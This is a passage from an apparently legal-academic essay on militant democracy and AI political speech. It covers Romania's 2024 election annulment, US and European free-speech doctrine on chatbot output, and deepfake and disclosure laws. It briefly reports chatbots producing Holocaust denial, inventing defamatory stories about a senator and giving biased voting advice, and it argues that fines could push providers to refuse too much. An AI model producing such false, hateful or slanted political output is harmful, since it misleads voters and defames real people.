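Guilt is harder to establish, because complicity ordinarily means helping somebody else to commit an offence, and a chatbot cannot commit one. Prosecutors will probably need to identify a human decision, such as releasing a system that its makers knew might deny the Holocaust, or leaving the post up after learning of it. The second is probably easier to argue, since the post stayed up for two days. If Grok had given the same answer privately to one user, there would have been no such period in which to remove it. The breadth of the inquiry is also a weakness, because a conviction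 over deepfakes would settle nothing about political or historical speech.

### New duties for AI providers

Prosecution comes after the speech and applies only to speech that is already illegal. States could also require providers to act beforehand, including on lawful political content.

In a June 2026 study for the Council of Europe's Steering Committee on Democracy, Helberger and colleagues recommend that the organisation give substantive guidance on the risks that generative AI poses to democracy and political equality, monitor its use in elections, and help states reduce their dependence on a few suppliers. They conclude that making the technology safe is not enough, because its effects depend on who controls it. A handful of very large companies lead its development, and many of them run the leading social media platforms or have ties to them. Loewenstein was concerned with parties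 that used democratic freedoms to win power. Helberger and colleagues are at least as worried about the companies that own the means of communication, which militant democracy was not designed to restrain.

Their main recommendations are addressed to the Council of Europe, which could develop them into guidance for states and companies. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, makes more specific recommendations in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It wants states to ensure that online intermediaries' AI algorithms do not favour particular parties or candidates, and it wants independent, continuing audits. It also accepts that states may ban some paid political advertising on social media during election periods, particularly where the advertiser uses AI to target small groups or to distribute messages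 automatically in bulk.

A ban on bulk automation applies to every party alike and follows Loewenstein's plan of legislating against techniques. The duty not to favour anyone is harder to apply to a chatbot. If a user asks which parties have threatened the independence of the courts, an accurate answer will hurt some parties more than others. Brazil avoided part of this problem in 2026 by barring chatbots from giving voting advice.

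Under these duties, a provider that can be fined for what its system writes, but never for what it refuses to write, will probably refuse too much. That would limit the gains from generative AI that Helberger and colleagues also describe, such as translation, accessible formats and cheaper outreach for organisations with limited resources, and small campaigns would lose more than parties with paid staff.

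### Overriding a vote: Romania, 2024

Annulling an election goes much further, because it cancels the choice of voters who broke no rules. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 per cent, more than two million votes. A run-off was due on 8 December.

The chronology in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) shows how quickly Romania's institutions changed course. On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence announced that it had seen signs of cyber-attacks on the election, and that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. It did not name him, but the public easily recognised Georgescu. On 2 December, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence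 notes behind the council's statement. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the Court received many annulment requests the next day. On 6 December the judges, acting on their own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election, including run-off votes already cast.

In *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Romania held that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes a right to accurate information about the candidates and protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence. The judges found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that got around electoral law and exploited the platforms' algorithms. They also found that his promotional material lacked the marks that the law requires on electoral advertising, and that his exposure had reduced that of his rivals in direct proportion. He had reported a campaign budget of zero, which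 the judges considered plainly inconsistent with the size of his campaign.

The judges mentioned artificial intelligence several times, but they did not identify any AI system, fabricated video or machine-written post. They described in detail only unlabelled promotion, the exploitation of recommendation algorithms and undeclared money. They wrote that voters had been misinformed, but quoted no false statement. They also named no foreign state, although Marcia describes the annulment as a response to massive Russian hybrid attacks. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for limiting AI-generated speech than its language suggests.

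The judges took their evidence from the notes of four Romanian security and intelligence services. AP's *Romania's top court annuls first round of presidential vote* describes an alleged Russian campaign of thousands of accounts on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram. According to the judges, the notes from two of the services also contradicted Georgescu's declaration of zero spending. That declaration was the strongest fact, because anybody could compare it with the visible campaign, but it did not establish who had paid or how many votes the money had changed, and the judges estimated neither.

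The president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly then asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may annul an election. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian ruling itself and set out general standards, which nonetheless bear on it closely:

- A court's power to annul an election on its own initiative, if it has one, should be clearly regulated and limited to exceptional circumstances.
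- The candidates affected must have a chance to submit evidence and arguments.
- The irregularities must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. Proof that they did so would be too much to ask.
- The court must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and may not rely solely on classified intelligence.

The Commission also distinguished the content of candidates' messages from how campaigns are funded and disclosed. It found it hard to see how that content could justify annulling an election, and it noted that success on social media does not by itself show that a candidate broke the rules.

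On that last distinction, the Romanian judges did fairly well, since they relied mainly on money and missing labels and did not condemn Georgescu's opinions. They did worse on procedure. The constitutional clause they used gives them a general duty to oversee presidential elections and does not mention annulment on their own initiative. They published no account of how they had tested the intelligence services' claims, which Georgescu complained he had no chance to refute. In Germany, by contrast, the NPD had more than three years to contest the case against it, and the Federal Constitutional Court had to be satisfied that the state's own informants had not produced the evidence.

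Other courts did not correct this. Moldova 1's *Romanian high court rejects Georgescu’s appeal on election annulment* reports that Georgescu also lost his challenge in the ordinary Romanian courts. In February 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his application as inadmissible because the Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and the Romanian president is not part of one. The right to a fair trial did not apply either, because the dispute concerned a political right. So the court never decided whether the annulment was justified.

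The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, found that by then Georgescu's main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, but nobody had proved the Russian influence the notes alluded to. Dan had promised a detailed report explaining the annulment, but nearly two years after the ruling he had not published one, according to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*.

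Prosecutors accuse Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others of acting against the constitutional order. According to Mares (2026), in *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*, the case concerns an alleged plan by Potra's group to infiltrate the protests that followed the annulment and provoke violence. In March 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal excluded much of the evidence as unlawfully obtained, according to Brussels Signal's *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’* (2026). The High Court still cleared the trial to go ahead on 6 August, Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*. Because the trial is about the alleged plan, even a conviction would not show that the TikTok campaign decided the first round.

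Marcia describes the general reaction to the ruling as relatively positive. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) treats the ruling as a militant defence of democracy, but also sets out the case that the judges overreached. On the ruling's second anniversary, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, told Novacovici and Hera that the annulment remained a black stain on the court's history (*Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, 2026).

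### Marcia's questions: what threshold, and who decides

Marcia uses the term "digital militant democracy" for the phase that Romania represents, in which democratic states increasingly defend elections against digital manipulation, disinformation and hybrid interference, all of which AI strengthens. She thinks constitutional law has to respond, but she does not think courts should improvise the response case by case.

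She first asks when ordinary campaigning becomes a breach serious enough for the state to intervene. The threshold could depend on how many voters the material reached, how much of it was false or manipulated, or how close to the vote it appeared. She also asks whether the rules should extend beyond platforms to encrypted messaging, informal networks of supporters and foreign operations. She leaves both questions open. Reach alone would be a poor measure, since a popular, lawful campaign would also reach many voters, so a workable threshold would have to combine reach with a proven breach of some other rule.

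Marcia sees the appeal of letting constitutional courts decide, since they can react to threats that no legislature foresaw. But the courts may lack the expertise to tell spontaneous support from coordinated manipulation. Where democracy is already eroding, a government could use the same power to silence its opponents. A party might even spread a deepfake of itself to force a court to step in. In Norway, parliament decides, and two thirds of its members can order a new election if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission counts disinformation campaigns among such events, but Romania's first round would probably not have qualified, because nobody claimed that the TikTok campaign kept people from the polls.

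Marcia proposes adding digital interference to the ordinary procedures for correcting false campaign claims and contesting results. The law would define which kinds of interference count, who may complain and which body decides, and courts would work with electoral authorities and cybersecurity agencies. Much of this work would then happen during the campaign, when a correction can still reach voters. Romania's experience shows, however, that written rules are not enough. The country already required labels on electoral material, and its Central Electoral Bureau had issued a decision on the matter, but according to the defence council, the videos promoting Georgescu were not labelled.

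## The case against restricting political content, and whether it covers what AI systems say

Romania's judges cancelled a vote to protect democracy. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1932 that a democracy cannot save itself that way. Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's constitution, published *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy") while he was teaching in Cologne and the Weimar Republic was failing. The Nazis removed him from his post the following year. He wrote that if most of the people want to end popular rule, a government that stays in power against their will by force has already ended it. He thought a democrat should stay loyal to democracy even as it fell, and hope that the ideal of freedom would revive.

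In his 1952 lecture *What Is Justice?*, Kelsen accepted that a democratic government may use force against people who try to overthrow it by force, but held that it may not suppress the peaceful expression of ideas. He admitted that the line between expressing an idea and preparing to use force can be hard to draw, but thought democracy could last only if that line could be drawn.

Weimar is a less clear example than it seems. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, so a ban on them in 1930 would not have overridden most voters. But in July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who had little in common beyond opposing parliamentary democracy, together won more than half the seats in parliament, and no ban could have produced a democratic majority. Kelsen's objection has the most force against bans on parties with a large following, which are the only parties Germany can now ban under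 the potentiality rule.

### Who decides what counts as extremism

Even someone who rejects Kelsen's view has to say who decides which movements are enemies of democracy. Heinze (2025), in *How We Should—And Shouldn't—Ban Extremist Speech*, argues that nobody can decide this neutrally, because an idea is extreme only in relation to some political order. Roman patricians considered Spartacus an extremist. The Bolsheviks used the label against the class that had used it against them, and since 2022 Russian courts have applied it to people who peacefully oppose the war in Ukraine.

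Heinze, a law professor in London, tests the definition of extremism that the British government adopted in 2024. The definition covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy the fundamental rights of others. In a country that has abolished the death penalty, murderers have a fundamental right to life, so anyone who calls for their execution seems to fit the definition, yet nobody prosecutes such people. Heinze adds that every political programme relies on some violence, including that of the liberal state's police, so a ban on praising political violence may mainly punish those who are frank about it.

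He does not conclude that all political opinions are equally good, and he concedes that words such as "harm" and "consent" are malleable too, though courts use them every day. So the argument shows why procedure matters, but not that a fair ban is impossible. The Federal Constitutional Court admits that its protected core is a choice of values, and tries to make up for that by keeping the core small and letting the accused party contest the evidence.

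Heinze's rule applies to "longstanding, stable, and prosperous" democracies, and he names Canada and Denmark as likely examples. Under this rule, a state may punish speech that forms part of a crime or threatens identifiable people. It may limit noise and obstruction at protests if the same limits apply to every protest, and it may go further in an emergency such as an invasion. But it may not punish someone merely for expressing a repugnant viewpoint, live and in general terms, to a general audience. He therefore opposes the 2016 convictions of two British Islamists, Anjem Choudary and Mizanur Rahman, for soliciting support for Islamic State, to the extent that the convictions rested on such speech.

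Loewenstein wrote for fragile democracies, where militant democrats most want bans. Heinze warns that governments abuse the concept of extremism more the further a country drifts from stability, so bans are also riskiest in those democracies.

### Heinze's exception for online speech

Heinze reverses his conclusion for online speech. He would let a stable democracy punish general extremist statements there, even with no link to a crime, and calls this "militant democracy online". He argues that online messages reach huge audiences at once, that there are too many for judges to assess one by one, and that companies steer them with algorithms nobody outside can inspect. He also cites killers who had immersed themselves in extremist material online, including Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011.

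The exception covers so much political speech that little may remain of the rule. Heinze accepts that recordings of live speeches often end up online, which blurs his own categories. He cites murderers who read extremist material, but not how many other people read it and harmed nobody. And if courts cannot keep up with the volume, officials or companies must decide what is extremist, with less time and less independence than a judge. His warning that definitions can be manipulated applies even more to their decisions.

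Heinze makes a separate argument about AI. Machines now produce large volumes of "speech" that comes from no identifiable citizen, and he sees no reason to give it special protection merely because it is speech. He does not want to ban it, since much of it is useful. His points about reach and volume apply well to a network of automated accounts but poorly to a chatbot answering one person.

### From Dennis to Brandenburg

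American judges have tried for a century to draw the line Kelsen wanted between ideas and the use of force. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, adopted the appeal judge Learned Hand's test, under which judges ask whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the restriction on speech. Because overthrowing the government is so grave an evil, this test can justify punishing people who have almost no chance of succeeding. The German judges who banned the KPD five years later also disregarded the party's poor prospects.

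*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) set a much stricter test. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally, where he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing the white race. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. A state may now punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

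The justices in *Brandenburg* cited *Dennis* in support and did not overrule it, but a party that teaches revolution for the distant future would lose under Hand's formula and win under *Brandenburg*. The German rule now falls between the two, because it requires a realistic prospect of success but no imminent danger. The NPD's brochures would almost certainly be protected speech in the United States.

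The *Brandenburg* test presupposes a speaker with a purpose. When a chatbot writes a speech praising dictatorship, it is unclear whether anyone has directed the words toward any purpose. If the test applies, it protects nearly everything an AI system writes. Otherwise, the question is whose freedom a limit restricts.

### Sunstein's three classes of restriction

How strictly American judges review a limit on protected speech depends on how the limit selects that speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, applies the usual three classes to AI:

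- A viewpoint-based restriction forbids one side's opinion. Sunstein's example is a law forbidding AI to say anything negative about the president. Courts almost always strike such laws down.
- A restriction can also close off a whole subject without taking sides, such as a law forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy. It needs an exceptionally strong justification and usually fails.
- A content-neutral restriction does not depend on what anyone says. A public university might ban language models from its exams, for example. Courts often uphold such rules if they serve a significant interest, are narrowly tailored and leave people other ways to communicate.

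A rule that AI systems may not advocate abolishing democracy belongs to the first class, because it still lets them defend democracy. A legislature could make the rule neutral by forbidding AI to discuss forms of government, but that would suppress far more speech and probably still fail in court. Sunstein places a ban on deepfakes in the third class because it depends on how the material was made, though he says the question is not straightforward. Judges have been less receptive to election deepfake laws. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that a judge struck down one such law in California that August.

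The First Amendment does not protect libel, bribery, extortion or criminal solicitation, whether a person or an AI system produces them. Holocaust denial is protected speech in the United States, so a US prosecutor could not bring the case that Paris prosecutors are pursuing over Grok's posts.

These classes matter only if a restriction infringes somebody's rights. Sunstein thinks AI systems have no more rights than a toaster, at least for now, so any right infringed must belong to a person or a company.

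### Is anybody speaking?

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that when an AI system answers, no one with a constitutional right to speak is speaking. Salib, who teaches law in Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, wants legislatures to be able to stop AI systems from helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

He rules out the possible speakers one at a time. The Constitution gives no rights to the AI system. Its developers built it to say almost anything, cannot predict its answers, and would reject many of them. The user asked in order to hear something new, and people in a conversation do not speak each other's words. A company's speech rights derive from those of its members, so it cannot hold a right that none of them has. Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons. According to Lawfare, the legal website, Mackenzie Austin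 and Max Levy argue that speech requires a speaker who knows what is being said, while David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack the intent to communicate.

Salib still thinks there are limits on what governments may do. He thinks an AI system resembles a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may wish to hear. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) concerned the government's refusal of a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Salib would apply a similarly lenient test to restrictions on AI output.

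Sunstein, by contrast, thinks the government won the case because it has special power over its borders, and that the ruling's lasting importance is its recognition of listeners' rights. Salib responds by citing *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign-born union organiser's communist publications because he was already living in the United States. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners to interview.

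*Mandel* and *Pell* support Salib's claim that the speaker's status matters, but they concerned a border and a prison, where the state has unusual control over people. A chatbot's answer is more like a foreign pamphlet arriving by post. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans ask for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Salib treats *Lamont* as a case about privacy and forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which is plausible but does not fully explain why the Court relied on recipients' rights.

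Salib's test would allow many restrictions on political speech. He notes that the statute that kept Mandel out targeted people who advocated "the doctrines of world communism". By the same reasoning, a legislature with a sincere and legitimate reason could forbid chatbots to advocate communism or an end to democracy. His requirement that the reason not be a pretext would probably defeat a ban on criticising the president, but it would give little protection against a government that sincerely believes its opponents are extremists, which is the danger Heinze describes. A law against helping to make biological weapons does not raise this problem, because it need not mention politics.

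### The user's right to receive information

Even if Salib is right about speakers, the user may still have a strong claim. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that the best ground for protecting AI output is the interests of listeners. He quotes the American scholar Margot Kaminski, who holds that censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as bad for the reader as censoring one by Tolstoy. Bassini also thinks this view captures the main reason to protect AI output, which is suspicion of governments that want to control what people can find out.

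Bassini distinguishes coverage, which means a court must examine a restriction, from protection, which means the restriction fails. Even if what AI systems say is covered, a state could still forbid defamatory output or ban chatbots from school exams.

Heinze doubts that the listener's interest is a right when no speaker has one, and writes that its limits would have to be worked out separately. That is fair, because a right to hear whatever a machine might say has no obvious boundary. For example, it cannot oblige a company to build a system that answers every question. But the narrower claim that the state may not stop a willing company from answering a willing user does not require settling all of those limits, and it covers the most worrying cases.

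The user's claim also fits Kelsen's view of democracy. Citizens who are not allowed to read the arguments for a position are less free to form a majority for it, even though silencing an AI system overrides nobody's vote, since the system is not part of the people.

### The developer's right

Developers pick a model's training data, decide what it should aim at and write its guardrails. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the American think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that these are expressive decisions and that the First Amendment protects them alongside the user's right to receive ideas. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court found that platforms make protected choices when they decide which posts their feeds show. An article on Lawfare similarly compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction.

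This argument works better for the rules a company sets for its chatbot than for the chatbot's individual answers. A company's decision that its chatbot will not praise dictators is a recognisable editorial policy, and a state that ordered the company to drop or adopt it would be interfering with the company's judgement. But a sentence the chatbot writes about land reform may not reflect any decision by the company, as Salib says.

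A developer's right would also give the strongest claim to the companies that steer their models hardest towards particular opinions, since a company that aimed at balance would have less of a message to protect. Companies that call an answer their own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility when the answer is libellous. Bassini sees the same tension in social media companies, which long described themselves as neutral conduits and now claim rights as editors.

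### The person who publishes the output

The easiest case is a campaign worker who posts a leaflet that a chatbot drafted. Sunstein reasons that a law against using the text regulates a person, so it doesn't matter that AI wrote it. Likewise, if someone asks a chatbot for a libel about a neighbour and posts it, courts can ask what that person knew about its truth, as they would if a journalist repeated another journalist's story. Salib denies that a chatbot's answer is the user's speech when the chatbot gives it, but he accepts that a user can adopt its words, so he could agree with Sunstein about the posted leaflet.

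Publication does not protect an answer that an AI system gives a user privately, however, and it protects the operator of an automated campaign less than it might seem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical case in which a man tells an AI system to take down every politician who wants to regulate AI. The system chooses the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and tests which ones spread. A state responds by banning autonomous AI electioneering.

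The man can argue that he set the goal and that the messages are his, but he chose none of the words and may never have read them. Voters can claim a right to receive political messages, though few of them asked for these. The ban treats all parties alike but singles out elections, so under Sunstein's scheme a court would probably treat it as a restriction on a subject and demand a very strong reason. Under Salib's, an honest wish to protect elections from floods of automated messages would probably be enough. The choice between the two theories could therefore decide whether American states may regulate the kind of AI speech that most resembles what Loewenstein feared.

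### What the court in Garcia decided

American courts have said very little about any of this. The first order to address whether a language model's output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case unrelated to politics. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the product was dangerously designed.

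The company asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that its characters' words were protected speech that users had a right to receive. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Verfassungsblog's *Artificial Constitutionalism?* (2025), which Bassini co-wrote, explains that the company had compared its characters to figures in video games and people on social media, but had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* and distinguished a platform's algorithm, which carries out a human choice about posts, from a model that works autonomously.

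The judge did not rule that AI output can never be speech, and she left the company free to argue the point again. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a critical article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. She therefore recognised listeners' rights but still wanted proof that the users were receiving speech. For Bassini, it should be enough that the words read as speech to the people who encounter them.

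No higher court reviewed the order. A defendant cannot automatically appeal at once when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The question has come up again in a widow's suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes the company's free-speech defence. No court appears to have settled the question since *Garcia*.

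These suits are a poor guide to limits on political content. A judge could easily let a parent seek damages for a dangerous product and still forbid the government to choose which opinions people may read.

### If only listeners hold the right in Europe

European law protects listeners more directly, because Article 10 of the European Convention covers the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. The article gives this right to "everyone", which the scholar Katja de Vries, whom Bassini discusses, takes to exclude AI systems. She thinks the right to receive information suits their output best. Even if she is right, and neither the developer nor the publisher has a claim, a state's limit on what a chatbot may say would still have to pass the three-part test, because it restricts what users can receive.

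Users could sometimes bring the case themselves. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), three law professors complained that Turkey had blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted them as victims, although the order was not addressed to them, and found that Turkey had violated Article 10. But a year earlier, the court had rejected a complaint that one of them, Yaman Akdeniz, brought as an ordinary user of two blocked music sites. Someone who gets one refusal from a chatbot would probably be closer to Akdeniz's position in the music case, and may not know that a law caused the refusal.

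A state can also justify limiting a listener's right more easily than a speaker's. Silencing a speaker harms them even if somebody else is saying the same thing, but a reader who can find the same idea in a library has lost much less. A narrow limit on chatbots might therefore be upheld where a ban on a book would not.

The militant clause in Article 17 hardly applies to someone who only reads, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain the appeal of fascism is not destroying anybody's rights. Under the German Constitutional Court's Wunsiedel decision, the state also has no legitimate interest in protecting citizens from the mere intellectual effect of bad ideas, so a ban on private chatbot answers would need some other purpose.

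A government could also use the right to receive information to justify control, by claiming a duty to provide citizens with good information. Bassini finds only limited support for this argument. The Strasbourg judges referred to the public's right to be "properly informed" in 1979 but later dropped "properly". They have since required states to ensure that public broadcasting is accurate and impartial and that information from public authorities is reliable, but they have not established a general right not to be disinformed. Romania's Constitutional Court went further, holding that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates. If courts applied that idea to chatbots, the listener's right could support the content mandates it ought to prevent. A developer's right to free expression would be a useful second safeguard, and European judges have already extended Article 10 to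 companies, especially in the media.

### Pressure on chatbots, and the militant democrat's reply

Governments can change what chatbots say without passing a law. Jacob Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, wrote in late 2025 that officials "from Brussels to New Delhi, Warsaw to Washington" were using regulations, threats and public shaming to shape what people can learn from AI. His leading example is Gemma, a Google model that had invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that such models sometimes make things up, she told him to shut it down, and Google disabled consumer access the next day. Mchangama fears that officials will use this power over systems that are becoming part of search engines, email and word processors. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to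 criticize Trump* describes a more plainly political case from earlier in 2025, in which Missouri's attorney general made threats over chatbot answers that he regarded as censorship of President Trump.

After Grok insulted Polish politicians in July 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). He is right that an AI system has no freedom of speech of its own, but this does not answer Mchangama, who is concerned with the billions of people who use these systems.

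A militant democrat who accepts the German model has a better reply. Under that model, a minister may not act against a party until a court has ruled, so the militant democrat must object to a minister's phone call to a company as firmly as Mchangama does. They disagree over whether a law applied by independent judges could ever restrict an AI system's political answers. Blackburn's complaint did not need such a law, because a false and damaging claim about a named person is ordinary defamation. She could have sued over it without asking Google to withdraw a general-purpose AI model.

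One of Mchangama's examples is weaker than some of the others. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that several chatbots gave biased voting advice, steering users towards parties on the far left and far right. A public warning doesn't stop anyone from asking a chatbot questions, and publishing the findings gives voters more information. But the warning becomes a threat if companies believe a fine will follow.

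The militant democrat can also point out that if the state doesn't decide what chatbots say about politics, a few companies whose owners have political interests will. Free-speech law in America and Europe mostly restrains governments, and none of the four answers to the question of whose right is at stake gives users a claim against a company that slants its own model.

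## The case for regulating deception and disclosure instead of opinion

A legislature can avoid much of the dispute over whose right is at stake if it leaves opinions alone and regulates how people make and present political speech. Supporters of this approach argue that a cloned recording of a candidate misleads voters about that candidate whichever party benefits, and that voters have an interest in knowing who paid for an advertisement whether or not they agree with it. Loewenstein also wanted laws against techniques, but he chose the techniques of one movement, while these supporters want rules that bind every party.

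Rules on deception and disclosure also partly avoid the problem raised by Heinze, who doubts that anyone can define extremism neutrally. Officials applying them must decide whether a recording is genuine or whether an advertisement carries a label, which evidence can usually settle. The European Union, South Korea and many American states have adopted such rules, and American judges have struck down several of the state laws.

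### Labels on synthetic content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left Article 50 largely untouched, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *You Talkin' to Me*.

According to a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, companies that provide AI systems must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

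Organisations and professionals who use these systems must disclose deepfakes, meaning synthetic pictures or recordings that look or sound authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the software company Usercentrics, the Act exempts text that a person reviewed before publication. Compliance Kit's *Transparency Obligations under Art. 50 EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of global revenue.

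Under these rules, a campaign worker who edits a chatbot's leaflet does not have to label it, but an operator whose agents post thousands of messages that nobody has read probably has to label them. A chatbot's private answer needs no visible label, but the user must know that a machine is answering, and the provider must put a machine-readable mark on the text. The duty to label public text depends on human review, a test that resembles the Council of Europe's question of whether expression arose under an individual's agency. Human review is easy to claim, since outsiders can rarely check whether anyone read a text before it went out.

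A labelling duty does not guarantee free debate. China requires labels on AI-generated content too, alongside rules on what that content may say.

### Disclosure for political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements, whoever wrote them, to carry a clear label and show who paid, what they cost and whether the sponsor used targeting techniques, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It also limits how advertisers may target people online. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) says the regulation covers any political advertisement that reaches people in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based. Member states can fine sponsors and advertising companies up to 6 per cent of their annual income.

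This rule is neutral between opinions, but its effects have not been. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU before it applied, citing its demands and legal uncertainty. Parties with a large following can still reach people through ordinary posts, so the loss probably falls harder on new parties that need advertising to find an audience.

### Bans on impersonating candidates

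More than half of American states have passed laws against deceptive deepfakes in elections, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in The Washington Times (2026). Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person it depicts. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit describes it in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the law applies to anyone who knows or reasonably should know that the item is a deepfake and who intends to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. It covers the 90 days before an election or a party's nominating convention, and the absentee voting period. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

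California's AB 2839, from 2024, barred anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, the 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Hawaii chose criminal penalties, which The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring* (2026) gives as up to 30 days in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first violation, rising to a year and $2,000 for a second.

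### South Korea's 90 days

South Korea went further than any of these states. In December 2023 its National Assembly banned producing, editing or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election, even with a label. Outside that period, such material is lawful if labelled. The law was a compromise between legislators who disagreed sharply over how much to forbid, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*.

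The same newspaper's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* gives a maximum penalty of seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* gives five years or 30 million won for manipulating videos to help or hurt a candidate, which may be a separate offence under the same act.

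The figures suggest that officials find many more violations than they punish. South Korea's National Election Commission identified 129 unlawful deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February 2024 (The Star, *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election*, 2024). For the 2025 presidential election, the number of illegal items passed 10,000 (Ahn, *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, 2026). The two counts cover periods of different length, and both depend on how hard officials looked.

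The commission reported its first enforcement case only on 22 December 2025, when a local branch fined two people 5 million won each (about $3,400), according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). Before the June 2026 local elections, prosecutors assigned 600 investigators to AI-generated falsehoods and smears, and a candidate was reported to the police over a deepfake for the first time, according to two OECD entries, *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) and *South Korean Prosecution Mobilizes Against AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2026).

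Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that officials still struggled with material shared in closed groups and with ambiguous images. One image that caused controversy in May showed the back of a man who resembled the candidate Cho Kuk, wearing a party jacket and carrying shopping through a market. Anyone applying the ban to such a picture must first decide whether it depicts a candidate.

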